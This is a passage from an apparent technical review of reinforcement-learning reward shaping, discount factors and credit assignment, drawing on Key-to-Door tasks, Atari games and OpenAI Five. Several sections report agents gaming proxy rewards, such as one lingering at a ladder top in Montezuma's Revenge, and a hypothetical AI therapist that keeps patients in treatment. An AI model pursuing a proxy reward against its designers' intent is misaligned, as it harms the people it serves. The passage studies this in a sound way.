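Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse: any change that lacks this form, other than multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy score best unless the designer can assume more about the task. The plain bonus, for example, does no harm in this corridor at γ = 0.9 but makes a worse policy score best at 0.99. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by characterising every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

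Rewards chosen without such a rule rarely preserve the intended behaviour. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tested about 10 million dense reward functions on a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, each giving every state a random value between −1 and 1. Only 0.05% made the intended route the best one, though a sensible designer would do much better than chance.

The guarantee concerns the best policy and doesn't ensure that an agent will find it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. For such learners, shaping is a first guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* similarly attributes the practical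 success of potential-based shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values, because the shaping leaves every policy's return unchanged and so makes random exploration no easier.

Modern systems also do not always meet the assumptions of the proof. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee requires a potential that stays fixed. Many current methods revise their guidance during training, as value estimates improve or human feedback shifts, and may also rescale rewards before the agent learns from them.

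### Rewards that reduce the need for foresight

The best possible potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the return from each state if the agent acts optimally from then on. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for an action becomes

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

The first two terms add up to the long-run value of the action, and V*(s) is the long-run value of the best action available. The difference is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for every other (on average, if moves have random results). An agent with γ = 0 then acts optimally everywhere. In the corridor with a task discount of 0.99, every step towards the goal, including the last, gives a reward of 0, and every step back gives about −0.02. The γ inside the shaping term has to stay at 0.99 even though the agent's own γ is 0, because the shaping term makes the immediate reward reflect the distant goal.

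A reward like this reduces how far ahead an agent needs to look without making it neglect the future. An agent with γ = 0.99 that receives the same reward ranks all policies exactly as it did before. Suppose the designer later opens a door to a richer goal without updating the potential. Given time to relearn, the agent with γ = 0.99 would go for the richer goal, because the outdated potential still cancels out of its return. The agent with γ = 0 would keep following the old potential to the old goal.

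Nobody has V* in advance, so practical methods work with an estimate. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shaping alone wastes a good one, because an algorithm that keeps the original γ still tries to work out the long-term consequences for itself. Their method lowers the discount as well. Given an estimate h(s) of the value of each state and a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

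new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount = λγ

At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the estimate h for everything after that. Training starts with λ below 1 and raises it over time, so the agent relies more on h early and more on its own experience later.

A poor estimate does more harm when the agent relies on it more. If h is wrong by at most ε (ignoring any constant added to all states), the best policy for the altered task loses at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that limit is 10,000ε at λ = 0 and about 35ε at λ = 0.95.

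They illustrate this with a chain of ten states. A small reward lies just to the left of the start, while moving right brings a negative reward first and a positive one later. At γ = 0.9 the best policy always moves right. When they halved the discount factor and supplied no estimate, the agent acted short-sightedly. When they used the value function of an agent moving at random as the estimate, the agent found the best policy at the same halved discount factor. The value function of the short-sighted policy was a worse estimate, even though that policy collects more reward from the starting state than random movement does. A good estimate rises and falls from state to state in the same way as V*.

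Cheng and colleagues then tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs per method. One was an arm-reaching task with a reward of −1 at every step away from the target, which they class as sparse because the reward is the same everywhere off the target. A standard algorithm called soft actor-critic struggled on this task, with or without potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version learned much faster. The heuristic-guided version also learned faster on the four tasks with dense rewards, though the gain on one was minor and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. Lowering the discount without an informative estimate brought no improvement. Potential-based shaping did worse than the original reward, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to the change in the scale of the rewards. Such a change can hurt training even though shaping provably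 preserves the best policy.

A well-designed reward can reduce how much foresight an agent needs. Laud and DeJong used the term "reward horizon" for roughly how far ahead an agent has to look before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* quantifies a similar idea with the "subjective discount", the lowest γ at which a reward still favours the intended behaviour, provided that it also does so at every γ from there up to the task's own.

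Sowerby and colleagues chose rewards with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers under linear constraints. The rewards had to lie between −1 and 1 and make the intended action in every state better than any alternative by at least 0.01, both at the task's γ and at a chosen lower one. They required this margin because near-ties are hard to learn from. The table gives results for a corridor of 60 states with a task γ of 0.95.

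| Reward | Subjective discount | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.9249 | 13 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.9238 | 13 |
| As above, but −0.7 at every third state | 0.9510 | 20 |
| Rising rewards at every third state | 0.8232 | 6 |
| A designed reward for every state | 0.2128 | 1.3 |

With the fully dense reward, an agent that barely looks past its next step still reaches the goal. But adding a constant bonus at every third state meant the agent had to look further ahead, and it learned more slowly than with no subgoals. A state with a reward of −0.7 among states with a reward of −1 gives the agent a small incentive to step back into it. Rewards that rise towards the goal avoid this, because each subgoal gives a larger reward than the one before.

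The program must be given the intended behaviour in every state before it can design the reward, so these figures show what a dense reward can do in principle. A lower subjective discount wasn't always better, since agents on the grid with the lava pit learned fastest at an intermediate value.

### Finding the goal sooner

Placing rewards closer together can also reduce the computation needed for planning without changing γ. Zhai and colleagues analysed subgoals that an agent can reach only once per run, such as picking up a key. Their planner starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours, so the effect of a reward spreads back by one step per round. If only the goal gives a reward, the planner needs as many rounds as there are steps from start to goal. If the agent must pass through a fixed series of subgoals and each one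 gives a reward, the planner needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest stretch without a reward. In one of their mazes, this cut the number of rounds from 8 to 3, and the agent still took the shortest path.

When there are several routes with different subgoals, the result holds only under certain conditions on the rewards. One sufficient condition is that γ + γ^h is at most 1 and the reward for the goal is less than 1/(1 − γ^h) times the reward for a subgoal, where h is here the smallest number of steps between subgoals. At γ = 0.9, subgoals must be at least 22 steps apart, and at that spacing the goal's reward can be no more than about 1.1 times a subgoal's. Few practical tasks would qualify, but Zhai and colleagues found that intermediate rewards also helped outside these conditions. In a maze with three locked routes, after 80 training episodes, Q-learning reached the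 goal in all 100 trials when keys and doors were rewarded, but in only 10 when the goal alone was rewarded.

Added rewards can lead agents to take a longer route. In a maze with four doors, each key and each opened door gave a reward of 2. When the goal was worth 10, agents trained at γ = 0.9 settled on a 24-step route that collected 12 points on the way. When the goal was worth 1,000, they came to average about 12 steps and 4 points, close to the shortest route. Discounting made the short route attractive, because arriving 12 steps later cuts the value of the goal by 72%. At γ = 1, the long route would score about 8 points more than the short one, however much the goal was worth.

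Dense rewards can make a task easier even when they don't arrive any earlier. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure difficulty by how much search a simple algorithm needs. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward. With A available actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. The effective horizon differs from the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), and their analysis uses γ = 1.

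They compare three reward schedules for a task of T steps:

- If only one exact sequence of T actions pays, the effective horizon is about T.
- If every correct action pays 1 immediately, it hardly depends on T.
- If the agent earns the same points but receives them all in one sum at the end, it still hardly depends on T.

The last result follows because the algorithm judges an action by the total reward for the whole run. A correct first action raises the average total by one point no matter when the points arrive, so delay causes no trouble. The task becomes easier because partly correct attempts score more than entirely wrong ones, so the reward is dense in the sense of being finely graded. The customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where a graded final score helped and turn-by-turn credit didn't, fits this account. Delay might still cause trouble for a learner that mostly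 reinforces its recent actions.

On 155 benchmark tasks without randomness, estimates based on the effective horizon correlated with how much experience two standard algorithms needed, with rank correlations of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN on the tasks they solved. The estimates were less accurate at predicting the effect of shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues built 77 shaped versions of 33 grid tasks, and the predicted and actual changes in the experience needed correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For an older measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a planning window, the correlation was only 0.20 for PPO but 0.70 for DQN.

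Small rewards can also keep an agent from ever discovering a large one. In the grid worlds of *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, for example, the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach a goal worth 1 without a detour. It explores by the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε. If it has to make n particular moves that it doesn't yet prefer, its chance of making them all is (ε/A)^n. With A = 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 64,000 for three moves and about 1 in 10²¹ for thirteen.

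"Breadcrumbs" worth 1/26 each, placed every few steps along the best route, break the long search into short ones. When the breadcrumbs lead into a far corner instead, the agent learns to follow them there and gets stuck. Finding the goal would then take a number of episodes exponential in the length of the route. The goal is still worth far more than the breadcrumbs, and the agent doesn't discount late rewards, so its objective isn't short-horizon. It takes the small nearby rewards because it has never seen the large one, so raising γ wouldn't help.

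### Treating means as ends

The breadcrumbs in the corner were simply in the wrong place. Marklund and colleagues study rewards for something that really is a necessary step towards the goal. Their example has three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
2. The next state is the means to the goal. Being there costs 1. The agent can stay or move on.
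3. The goal pays a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step, which corresponds to a very long horizon. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, one full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. Staying at the means forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and trains the agent with a reward of 5 at the means instead of −1. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns about 1.03, so the agent goes to the means and stays there. Any reward above about 0.99 would have had the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

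This failure requires a long horizon. Suppose the agent starts from the means and discounts future rewards, with the same numbers as before. At γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 102 and staying is worth 50, so the agent goes to the goal. At γ = 0.99, moving on is worth 203 and staying is worth 500, so it stays. The best choice switches at a γ of about 0.96.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state task. They consider training rewards that mix the true reward with the optimal value function, which is high at the means because the goal comes next. If the value function's share of the mix stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the best policy for the training reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the agent can't visit the goal often and can stay in a state with high value but poor true reward.

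This is compatible with the result that V* is the ideal potential, because the designer uses V* differently in each case. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in V* to the reward, so an agent gains nothing by staying put instead of moving on. A designer who treats means as ends adds V* itself, so the agent receives it again at every step it stays.

Mixing up the two is easy when a program learns its reward from people's choices. People often prefer one action to another because of where it leads. If the program assumes that their choices reflect only immediate reward, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps it learns V* plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove that this reward also traps the agent at the means. (People who give rewards directly can create loops in a similar way, by praising progress.)

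In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. To complete the level, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

The theorem covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the mix to be too strict for real learned rewards. Their practical examples beyond games are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, where treatment involves resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist's training reward includes credit for each short abstention, and a cured patient stops coming, the best policy may be to keep asking for short abstentions instead of building up to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

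## Experiments: rewards that come between an action and its consequence

The agents that stayed at the means or circled the goal did so because it earned them more reward. An agent can also miss a late reward because it never learns which of its actions leads to it. Small rewards that arrive between the action and the late reward can make this more likely, even when the agent could pursue the late reward without giving up any of the small ones.

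Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built a set of tasks to study this. The agent moves through simulated rooms, which it sees from its own viewpoint. The standard run has three phases:

1. In the opening phase, usually 5 seconds long, the agent can do something that will matter later, such as picking up a key. It gets no reward for this.
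2. In the apple phase, it spends 30 seconds in another room, where it earns points by touching apples. Nothing it did in the opening phase affects the apples.
3. In the payoff phase, it can earn a final reward that depends on what it did in the opening phase.

About 450 steps of apple collecting, or 30 seconds at 15 actions a second, separate the useful action from its reward. The apple room has 120 squares, each with a 30% chance of holding an apple. At the standard 5 points per apple, an agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, compared with 10 for the final reward.

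In this design, the opening phase has a fixed length and no rewards, so an agent gives up no apples by fetching the key, and fetching it is the best policy at every γ above 0. A trained agent that leaves the key behind has therefore failed at credit assignment rather than chosen the apples over the door.

### How unrelated rewards hide a useful action

These agents learn with a policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when the return after it was higher than expected, and less likely when it was lower. After each run, the agent's adjustable parameters θ change in the direction

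Δθ = Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t | h_t) · R_t

Here π(a_t | h_t) is the probability the agent gave the action it took, based on what it had seen so far, and R_t is the sum of later rewards minus the sum the agent expected.

For an action in the opening phase, R_t includes every apple the agent later collects. The apples don't depend on that action, so over many runs they don't change the direction of the average update. But in any single run, a room that happens to hold many apples raises the return credited to every opening move, including walking past the key.

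Hung and colleagues measure the problem with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the squared length of the average update to the agent's behaviour in the opening phase, and the noise is how much that update varies from run to run. With γ = 1, the ratio is approximately

SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[Σ_{t∈P2} r_t] · C(θ) + Var[Δθ | no P2] )

P2 is the apple phase, so the first variance is that of the total apple reward. C(θ) depends on the agent's policy but not on any reward. The last term is the noise the agent would face without an apple phase. When the apple variance dominates, doubling it halves the ratio, so the agent needs about twice as many runs per update to compensate.

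The formula doesn't include the average apple reward, because the agent subtracts the reward it expects. It doesn't include the number of apples either. Thirty-six apples worth exactly 5 points each would add no noise once the agent reliably collected them all. More frequent rewards matter only indirectly, by raising the variance of the total if they vary independently of one another.

With 5-point apples, the total reward has a standard deviation of about 25 points, while the key is worth 10. If an agent saw only the totals, it would need roughly 50 runs with the key and 50 without for the average difference to reach two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 5, two runs of each kind would be enough. An untrained agent also picks up the key only by accident, and it has to work out which of its 75 opening moves mattered.

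Discounting reduces this noise, but here it also removes the signal. At γ = 0.96, a reward of 10 that arrives 450 steps later is worth about a ten-millionth of a point. At γ = 0.998 it is worth about 4 points, but most of the apples then count too, so their noise returns.

### Finding a coloured square

In the Passive Visual Match task, the agent starts each run facing a coloured square. In the payoff phase it sees four squares and earns 10 points for stepping in front of the one that matches, or 1 point for any other. Hung and colleagues' main agent, the Reconstructive Memory Agent, can search a store of its past observations. It solved this task with γ = 0.96, a horizon of less than two seconds. The agent chooses a square just before receiving the reward, so it has to remember the colour through the apple phase but doesn't have to plan across that phase.

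Active Visual Match changes only the opening phase, in which the agent now has to search two connected rooms for the square. The memory agent's results depended on how much reward the apples gave.

| Value of an apple | Average apple total | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Solved with γ close enough to 1 |
| 1 | 36 | 5 | Learned slowly at γ = 0.998 |
| 5 | 180 | 25 (variance 630) | Failed |

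With 5-point apples and γ = 0.96, the agent scored about 4.5 in the payoff phase. In the journal version, *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (2019), Hung and colleagues give the score for guessing as 3.25. The agent never learned to search for the square, but it did slightly better than guessing because it sometimes saw the square by accident and remembered it.

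The delay alone doesn't explain the failure, because agents with the same memory learned to search when the apples were worthless. But moving from 1-point to 5-point apples raises both the average reward and its variance, so this comparison can't show which of the two hurt learning.

### Rarer rewards that do more damage

Hung and colleagues separated them by making each apple worth r points with probability 1/r and nothing otherwise. The average total stays at 36 points whatever r is, while the variance rises with r. The table follows from their design, assuming the agent collects every apple.

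| Points per paying apple | Paying apples per run | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 14 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 36 | 19 |

In Active Visual Match, the memory agent failed completely at the higher variances. The researchers ran the same test on Key-to-Door, where the agent can pick up a key in the opening phase and needs it later to unlock the door to a 10-point reward. They used a simpler agent with an LSTM, a standard network that keeps a running summary of the past. This agent learned to fetch the key when the variance was low and did steadily worse as the variance rose.

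Apples that gave a reward became ten times rarer from the top of the table to the bottom, and the schedule with the fewest rewards did the most harm. If frequent rewards were the cause, that schedule should have done the least harm.

A second control kept the rewards frequent but removed most of the variance. The apple room always held 36 apples worth 5 points each, which gives the same average total as the standard room. Learning slowed at first, because an agent still learning to collect apples gets a different total each time. Letting the number of apples vary disrupted learning much more. Hung and colleagues also tried five learning rates on the noisiest versions, and their default did best, so a poor learning rate doesn't explain the failures either.

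So in these tasks, variance in the intervening rewards causes the damage, and giving them often is harmful only to the extent that it adds variance. The evidence covers one family of tasks with five training runs per condition, but it agrees with the formula, and the two controls test it from opposite directions.

Hung and colleagues call their task structure contrived, and its simplicity limits what it can show about impatience. Agents give up nothing to get the key, so they never have to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Suppose an agent had to give up one 5-point apple at the start of the apple phase to get the key. At γ = 0.998, the door is worth only about 4 points from there, so an agent that understood the task perfectly would leave the key. The experimenter could then no longer tell whether an agent that left the key had failed to learn the task or was maximizing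 its discounted reward. The experiments also score agents on the task they trained on, so they don't test whether an agent trained with apples would ignore late rewards in a new task.

### Temporal Value Transport

If noise from the apples hides the value of the key, a learner could do better by skipping the apples when it assigns credit. Hung and colleagues built an algorithm for this called Temporal Value Transport, which uses the agent's own memory searches to decide where credit should go:

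1. The agent stores a compressed record of every step.
2. At each step it predicts its future reward, and it searches its memory for records that improve the prediction. In front of the door, the useful record is the one that shows whether it picked up the key.
3. When a search is strong enough to pass a set threshold, the algorithm takes the value predicted just afterwards and adds a share of it to the rewards of the remembered steps.
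4. The agent then learns from the altered rewards in the ordinary way, with γ = 0.96.

If the search happens at step t′, the reward for an earlier step t becomes

r_t + α · w_{t′}[t] · V̂_{t′+1}

Here w is the weight the search gave to the record of step t, V̂ is the predicted value, and α, set to 0.9, reduces the value each time the algorithm passes it back. Steps within one planning horizon of the search (here 25 steps) get no extra value because ordinary learning already reaches them.

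At first, the agent picks up the key by chance on a few runs and reaches the reward behind the door. It learns to retrieve its memory of the key to predict that reward, and from then on, retrieving that memory passes value back to the moves that led to the key.

With 5-point apples, this agent solved Active Visual Match and Key-to-Door, which no comparison agent did reliably. In Active Visual Match it learned faster than the ordinary memory agent did when apples were worth nothing. It also coped with a 60-second apple phase, and with a five-phase task in which it had to fetch a key, collect apples, open a door to see a coloured square, collect more apples and then pick the matching square. When all the outcomes were bad, it learned to take the key that led to a loss of 1 instead of losing 10 or 20.

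In the opening phase of Key-to-Door, the returns the agent learned from varied almost 100 times less than the undiscounted returns from the same runs. The agent therefore learned to act for a reward more than 30 seconds away, even though its nominal horizon was under two seconds. The rule of thumb that an agent's horizon is 1/(1−γ) holds only if late rewards influence early actions through γ alone.

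The transported value is an invented reward, and it lacks the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. Hung and colleagues note that it biases the agent's objective when a task needs only short-term credit. On one such task, matching pictures to directions, the agent did somewhat worse than the same agent without transport. The method also needs a first success. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must find an elaborate sequence of moves before receiving any reward, the transport was never triggered.

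Hung and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the problem comes from discounted utility theory, which most reinforcement learning assumes. Discounting at γ = 0.96 gives the late reward almost no weight, but LSTM agents with γ = 1 also failed when the apple variance was high. Engineers use discounting to control this kind of noise, and removing the discount leaves the noise in place.

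### The same game with immediate or delayed reward

The apples add both a delay and unrelated rewards. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) tested the delay alone by changing only when a simple game gives rewards.

In each run of Catch, a ball falls down a 7-by-7 grid 20 times, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. In the standard version, each catch earns 1 point immediately. In the delayed version, the agent receives all its points at the last step of the run. Both versions have the same rules and moves, and the same play earns the same total score.

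IMPALA, an ordinary agent, solved the standard version with γ = 0.90, a horizon of 10 steps. On the delayed version it did best with γ = 0.99, but after 200 million steps it still averaged only 13 catches out of 20 over four training runs. It did worse with more balls per episode, which lengthen the delay and make each catch a smaller part of the final sum, so the other catches act as noise, as the apples did.

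This comparison is close to a fair test of reward timing, and its result is evidence against the worry that dense rewards make agents short-horizon. Frequent rewards let an agent with a short horizon play the whole game well, because each ball is a separate problem that ends within a few steps. The comparison doesn't test games in which catching one ball makes a later one harder to reach.

Raposo and colleagues then added a module that learns which past states help to predict the present reward. It fits the equation

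r_t ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) · Σ_{k<t} c(s_k)

The function b covers what the current state explains by itself, and c gives the contribution of each earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, determines whether the past matters at this moment. Once the module has learned c, the agent can apply it to a state as soon as it gets there, without waiting for the late reward. They call this number a synthetic return and train the agent on

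new reward = α · c(s_t) + β · r_t

where α and β set the weight of each part. On delayed Catch, the synthetic return rose sharply at each successful catch and dipped slightly at each miss. The module had in effect rebuilt the immediate rewards that the experimenters had taken away. With it, the agent made all 20 catches after 60 million steps, at the same γ of 0.90 that was enough for the standard game.

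Raposo and colleagues also built a small grid version of Key-to-Door, with 15 steps to find the key, 60 steps to collect apples worth 1 point each and up to 10 steps to open a door worth 5. The ordinary agent collected the apples but didn't learn to fetch the key consistently. The agent with synthetic returns did both, and its synthetic return spiked when it picked up the key and stayed near zero while it ate apples. They say that a high γ isn't generally helpful here, even for the ordinary agent, whereas it was necessary in delayed Catch. The two games differ in what happens between the action and its reward, so lengthening the horizon helps in delayed Catch but may add mostly noise in Key-to-Door.

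Synthetic returns also rest on assumptions that don't hold in many tasks. The gate works best if each state matters to only one later moment. If several earlier states predict the same reward, the method doesn't determine which of them gets the credit. The agent can also count the same reward twice, because it may receive both the synthetic return and the reward itself. Raposo and colleagues found that a low γ keeps this double counting from causing problems in practice.

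A related method learns a reward for every step from a single score for the whole run. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, train a model so that its step rewards add up to that score. To save computation, they estimate the sum by scaling up from a random sample of steps, which also favours step rewards that vary little within a run. They report large improvements over earlier methods on simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of a run.

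If the step rewards add up exactly to the original score, an agent that doesn't discount will rank all runs as that score did. But the method then trains the agent on them with an ordinary discounting algorithm, which can favor a run with a lower total, as in the two-option example. So turning a sparse reward into a dense one can solve the credit problem but also bring back a preference for early rewards.

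### Atari Skiing

Researchers designed Catch and Key-to-Door to make a point, but the Atari game *Skiing*, which came from an outside company, also has a long delay. The player skis downhill and tries to pass through every gate as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. According to *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the player gets a single reward at the end, proportional to the time taken. Scores are negative. The best possible is −3,272, the human benchmark is −4,337 and random play gets about −17,098.

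Raposo and colleagues also describe the penalties for missed gates as coming at the end of the run, as does *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021). The timing of the deduction for ordinary elapsed time is less certain, and it affects what the game tests. If the game deducts these points only at the end, *Skiing* resembles delayed Catch. If it deducts them during the run, heading straight down past the gates saves points early but loses more later. A short-horizon agent would then have a reason to miss gates, whereas it has no reason to leave the key behind in Key-to-Door.

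Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues approached the game by varying γ. Their agent, Agent57, trains 32 policies in one network, each with its own γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999 (horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps), and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus arrives much more often than game points do, so the researchers pair a large bonus weight with a low γ and a small one with a high γ. At the start of each game, a selection rule picks one of the 32 policies, usually one with the best recent undiscounted scores but sometimes another at random.

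On *Skiing*, the selection rule settled on a high γ soon after the agent began to learn. On several other games, it chose a low γ at first and higher ones later in training. With a fixed γ of 0.9999, an older agent, R2D2, beat the human benchmark on *Skiing* but was very unstable across the full set of games. Choosing γ for each game avoids this trade-off.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on *Skiing*, the last game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the slow progress on *Skiing* to the noisier returns that come with a high discount factor (γ).

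Raposo and colleagues' agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best Agent57 run by their count. They trained it on synthetic returns alone, ignoring the game's own reward, and kept γ at 0.99. The ordinary IMPALA agent learned nothing useful. The comparison favors their method because the results come from the best 4 of 40 runs with randomly chosen settings. They report that results varied considerably even between runs with similar settings.

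*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports that a simpler agent, C-DQN, also did well on *Skiing*, beating Agent57's score with less than 0.1% of the computation. According to the paper, γ has to be at least about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998, for the agent to connect an early missed gate with the final penalty. C-DQN had the advantage of a γ tuned for this game, while Agent57 had to find a suitable one by itself.

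These results suggest that much of the difficulty of *Skiing* comes from a γ that is too low, since two agents without a special credit-assignment module did well once γ was high enough. In Key-to-Door with noisy apples, agents still did not pick up the key even with γ at or near 1. Agents that fail at either task appear short-sighted, but raising γ fixes the problem only in *Skiing*.

### Key tasks in 2025 and 2026

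Researchers still use tasks with keys and doors to test credit assignment. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares ways of learning extra rewards on a key task with distractor states, which can draw an agent into a worse policy. Three of the reward-shaping methods did worse than the original reward, apparently because the extra rewards could strengthen the pull of the distractors. In Hung's tasks, the distracting rewards were part of the environment rather than added to help the agent. Agents learned efficiently with a method that combined learned rewards and exploration bonuses.

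*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the credit for an outcome among the agent's actions according to how much each one adds compared with what a baseline policy would have done. In a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, although picking up the key gave no reward itself. The best route takes only 13 steps, so this tests credit along a chain of dependent actions more than credit across a long stretch of unrelated reward. The method also needs extra simulation. On one task, it learned from fewer runs than the standard method but didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

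*Look Back* (2026) tests an agent that moves along a line past a key, then past distractor rewards of random size, then to a door and a treasure. Getting the treasure requires both the key and the opened door. The agent uses a learned model to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it can compare two versions of a run directly. Over five training runs per method, this reduced the number of interactions the agent needed to learn its policy. But the model itself required 44,032 recorded steps for training and another 33,024 for validation and testing.

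## Experiments: games and robots trained with frequent or rare rewards

Researchers built the key-and-door tasks to isolate one cause of short-sighted behaviour. Video games and simulated robots better reflect how engineers use dense rewards, but experiments on them often change the discount factor or reward quality along with reward frequency.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other team's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to control all five heroes of a team, which acts about 20,000 times per game. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions in two straight games, lasting 38 and 21 minutes. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, counting games that its opponents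 abandoned.

The researchers wanted the program to win, but they also rewarded many smaller events:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of its maximum | 5 | Team |
| Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Tower, depending on its tier | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger troops ("megas") | 4 | Team |
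| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Each point of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Change in own health, as a share of its maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in own mana (energy for spells), as a share of its maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
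| Killing one's own troops to deny the enemy gold | 0.15 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy soldier | −0.16 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, so the researchers made the reward for the kill itself negative to reduce the total. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so to keep late events from dominating training, the researchers shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play.

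These rewards change the task. Berner and colleagues modelled them loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply here. A team is rewarded only once for destroying a building but can keep earning rewards for gold until the game ends, so a team that is ahead might in principle earn more reward by delaying its win. The paper doesn't report any team doing this.

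The researchers measured the planning horizon in game time. Each step lasts 0.133 seconds, so the horizon is 0.133/(1 − γ) seconds. Over ten months of training, they raised it from 60 seconds (about 450 steps) to 840 seconds (about 6,300 steps). Ten minutes before the end of a game, the 5 points for winning are worth about 0.0002 with the 60-second horizon and 2.4 with the 840-second horizon. Early in training, the program therefore learned almost entirely from the smaller rewards, except in the last few minutes of a game.

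Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with shrinking gains, up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The rewards were the same in every version, so the experiment separates the effect of discounting from that of reward density. It shows that an agent with dense rewards can learn to use a horizon of thousands of steps, and that it wins less often with a shorter one. The agent was already skilled, so the result may not hold for training from scratch.

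In another experiment, the researchers removed all the smaller rewards and trained an agent only on winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The agent regularly beat the hand-written program, which surprised the researchers, but it needed far more experience than an agent trained with the full set of rewards.

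This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward density, because the win-or-lose agent had a horizon of one hour and the other agent had one of 180 seconds. The researchers could hardly have used 180 seconds for both, since a reward for winning would then keep less than a millionth of its value at the start of a 45-minute game, compared with about 47% with a one-hour horizon. They could have trained an agent with the full set of rewards and a one-hour horizon, but they don't report doing so.

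After watching the win-or-lose agent's games, Berner and colleagues concluded that it played less effectively at the beginning and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. If dense rewards made agents neglect the distant future, the agent without them should have played the opening better. Its weak opening looks more like a failure of credit assignment, since the opening moves are the furthest from the only reward.

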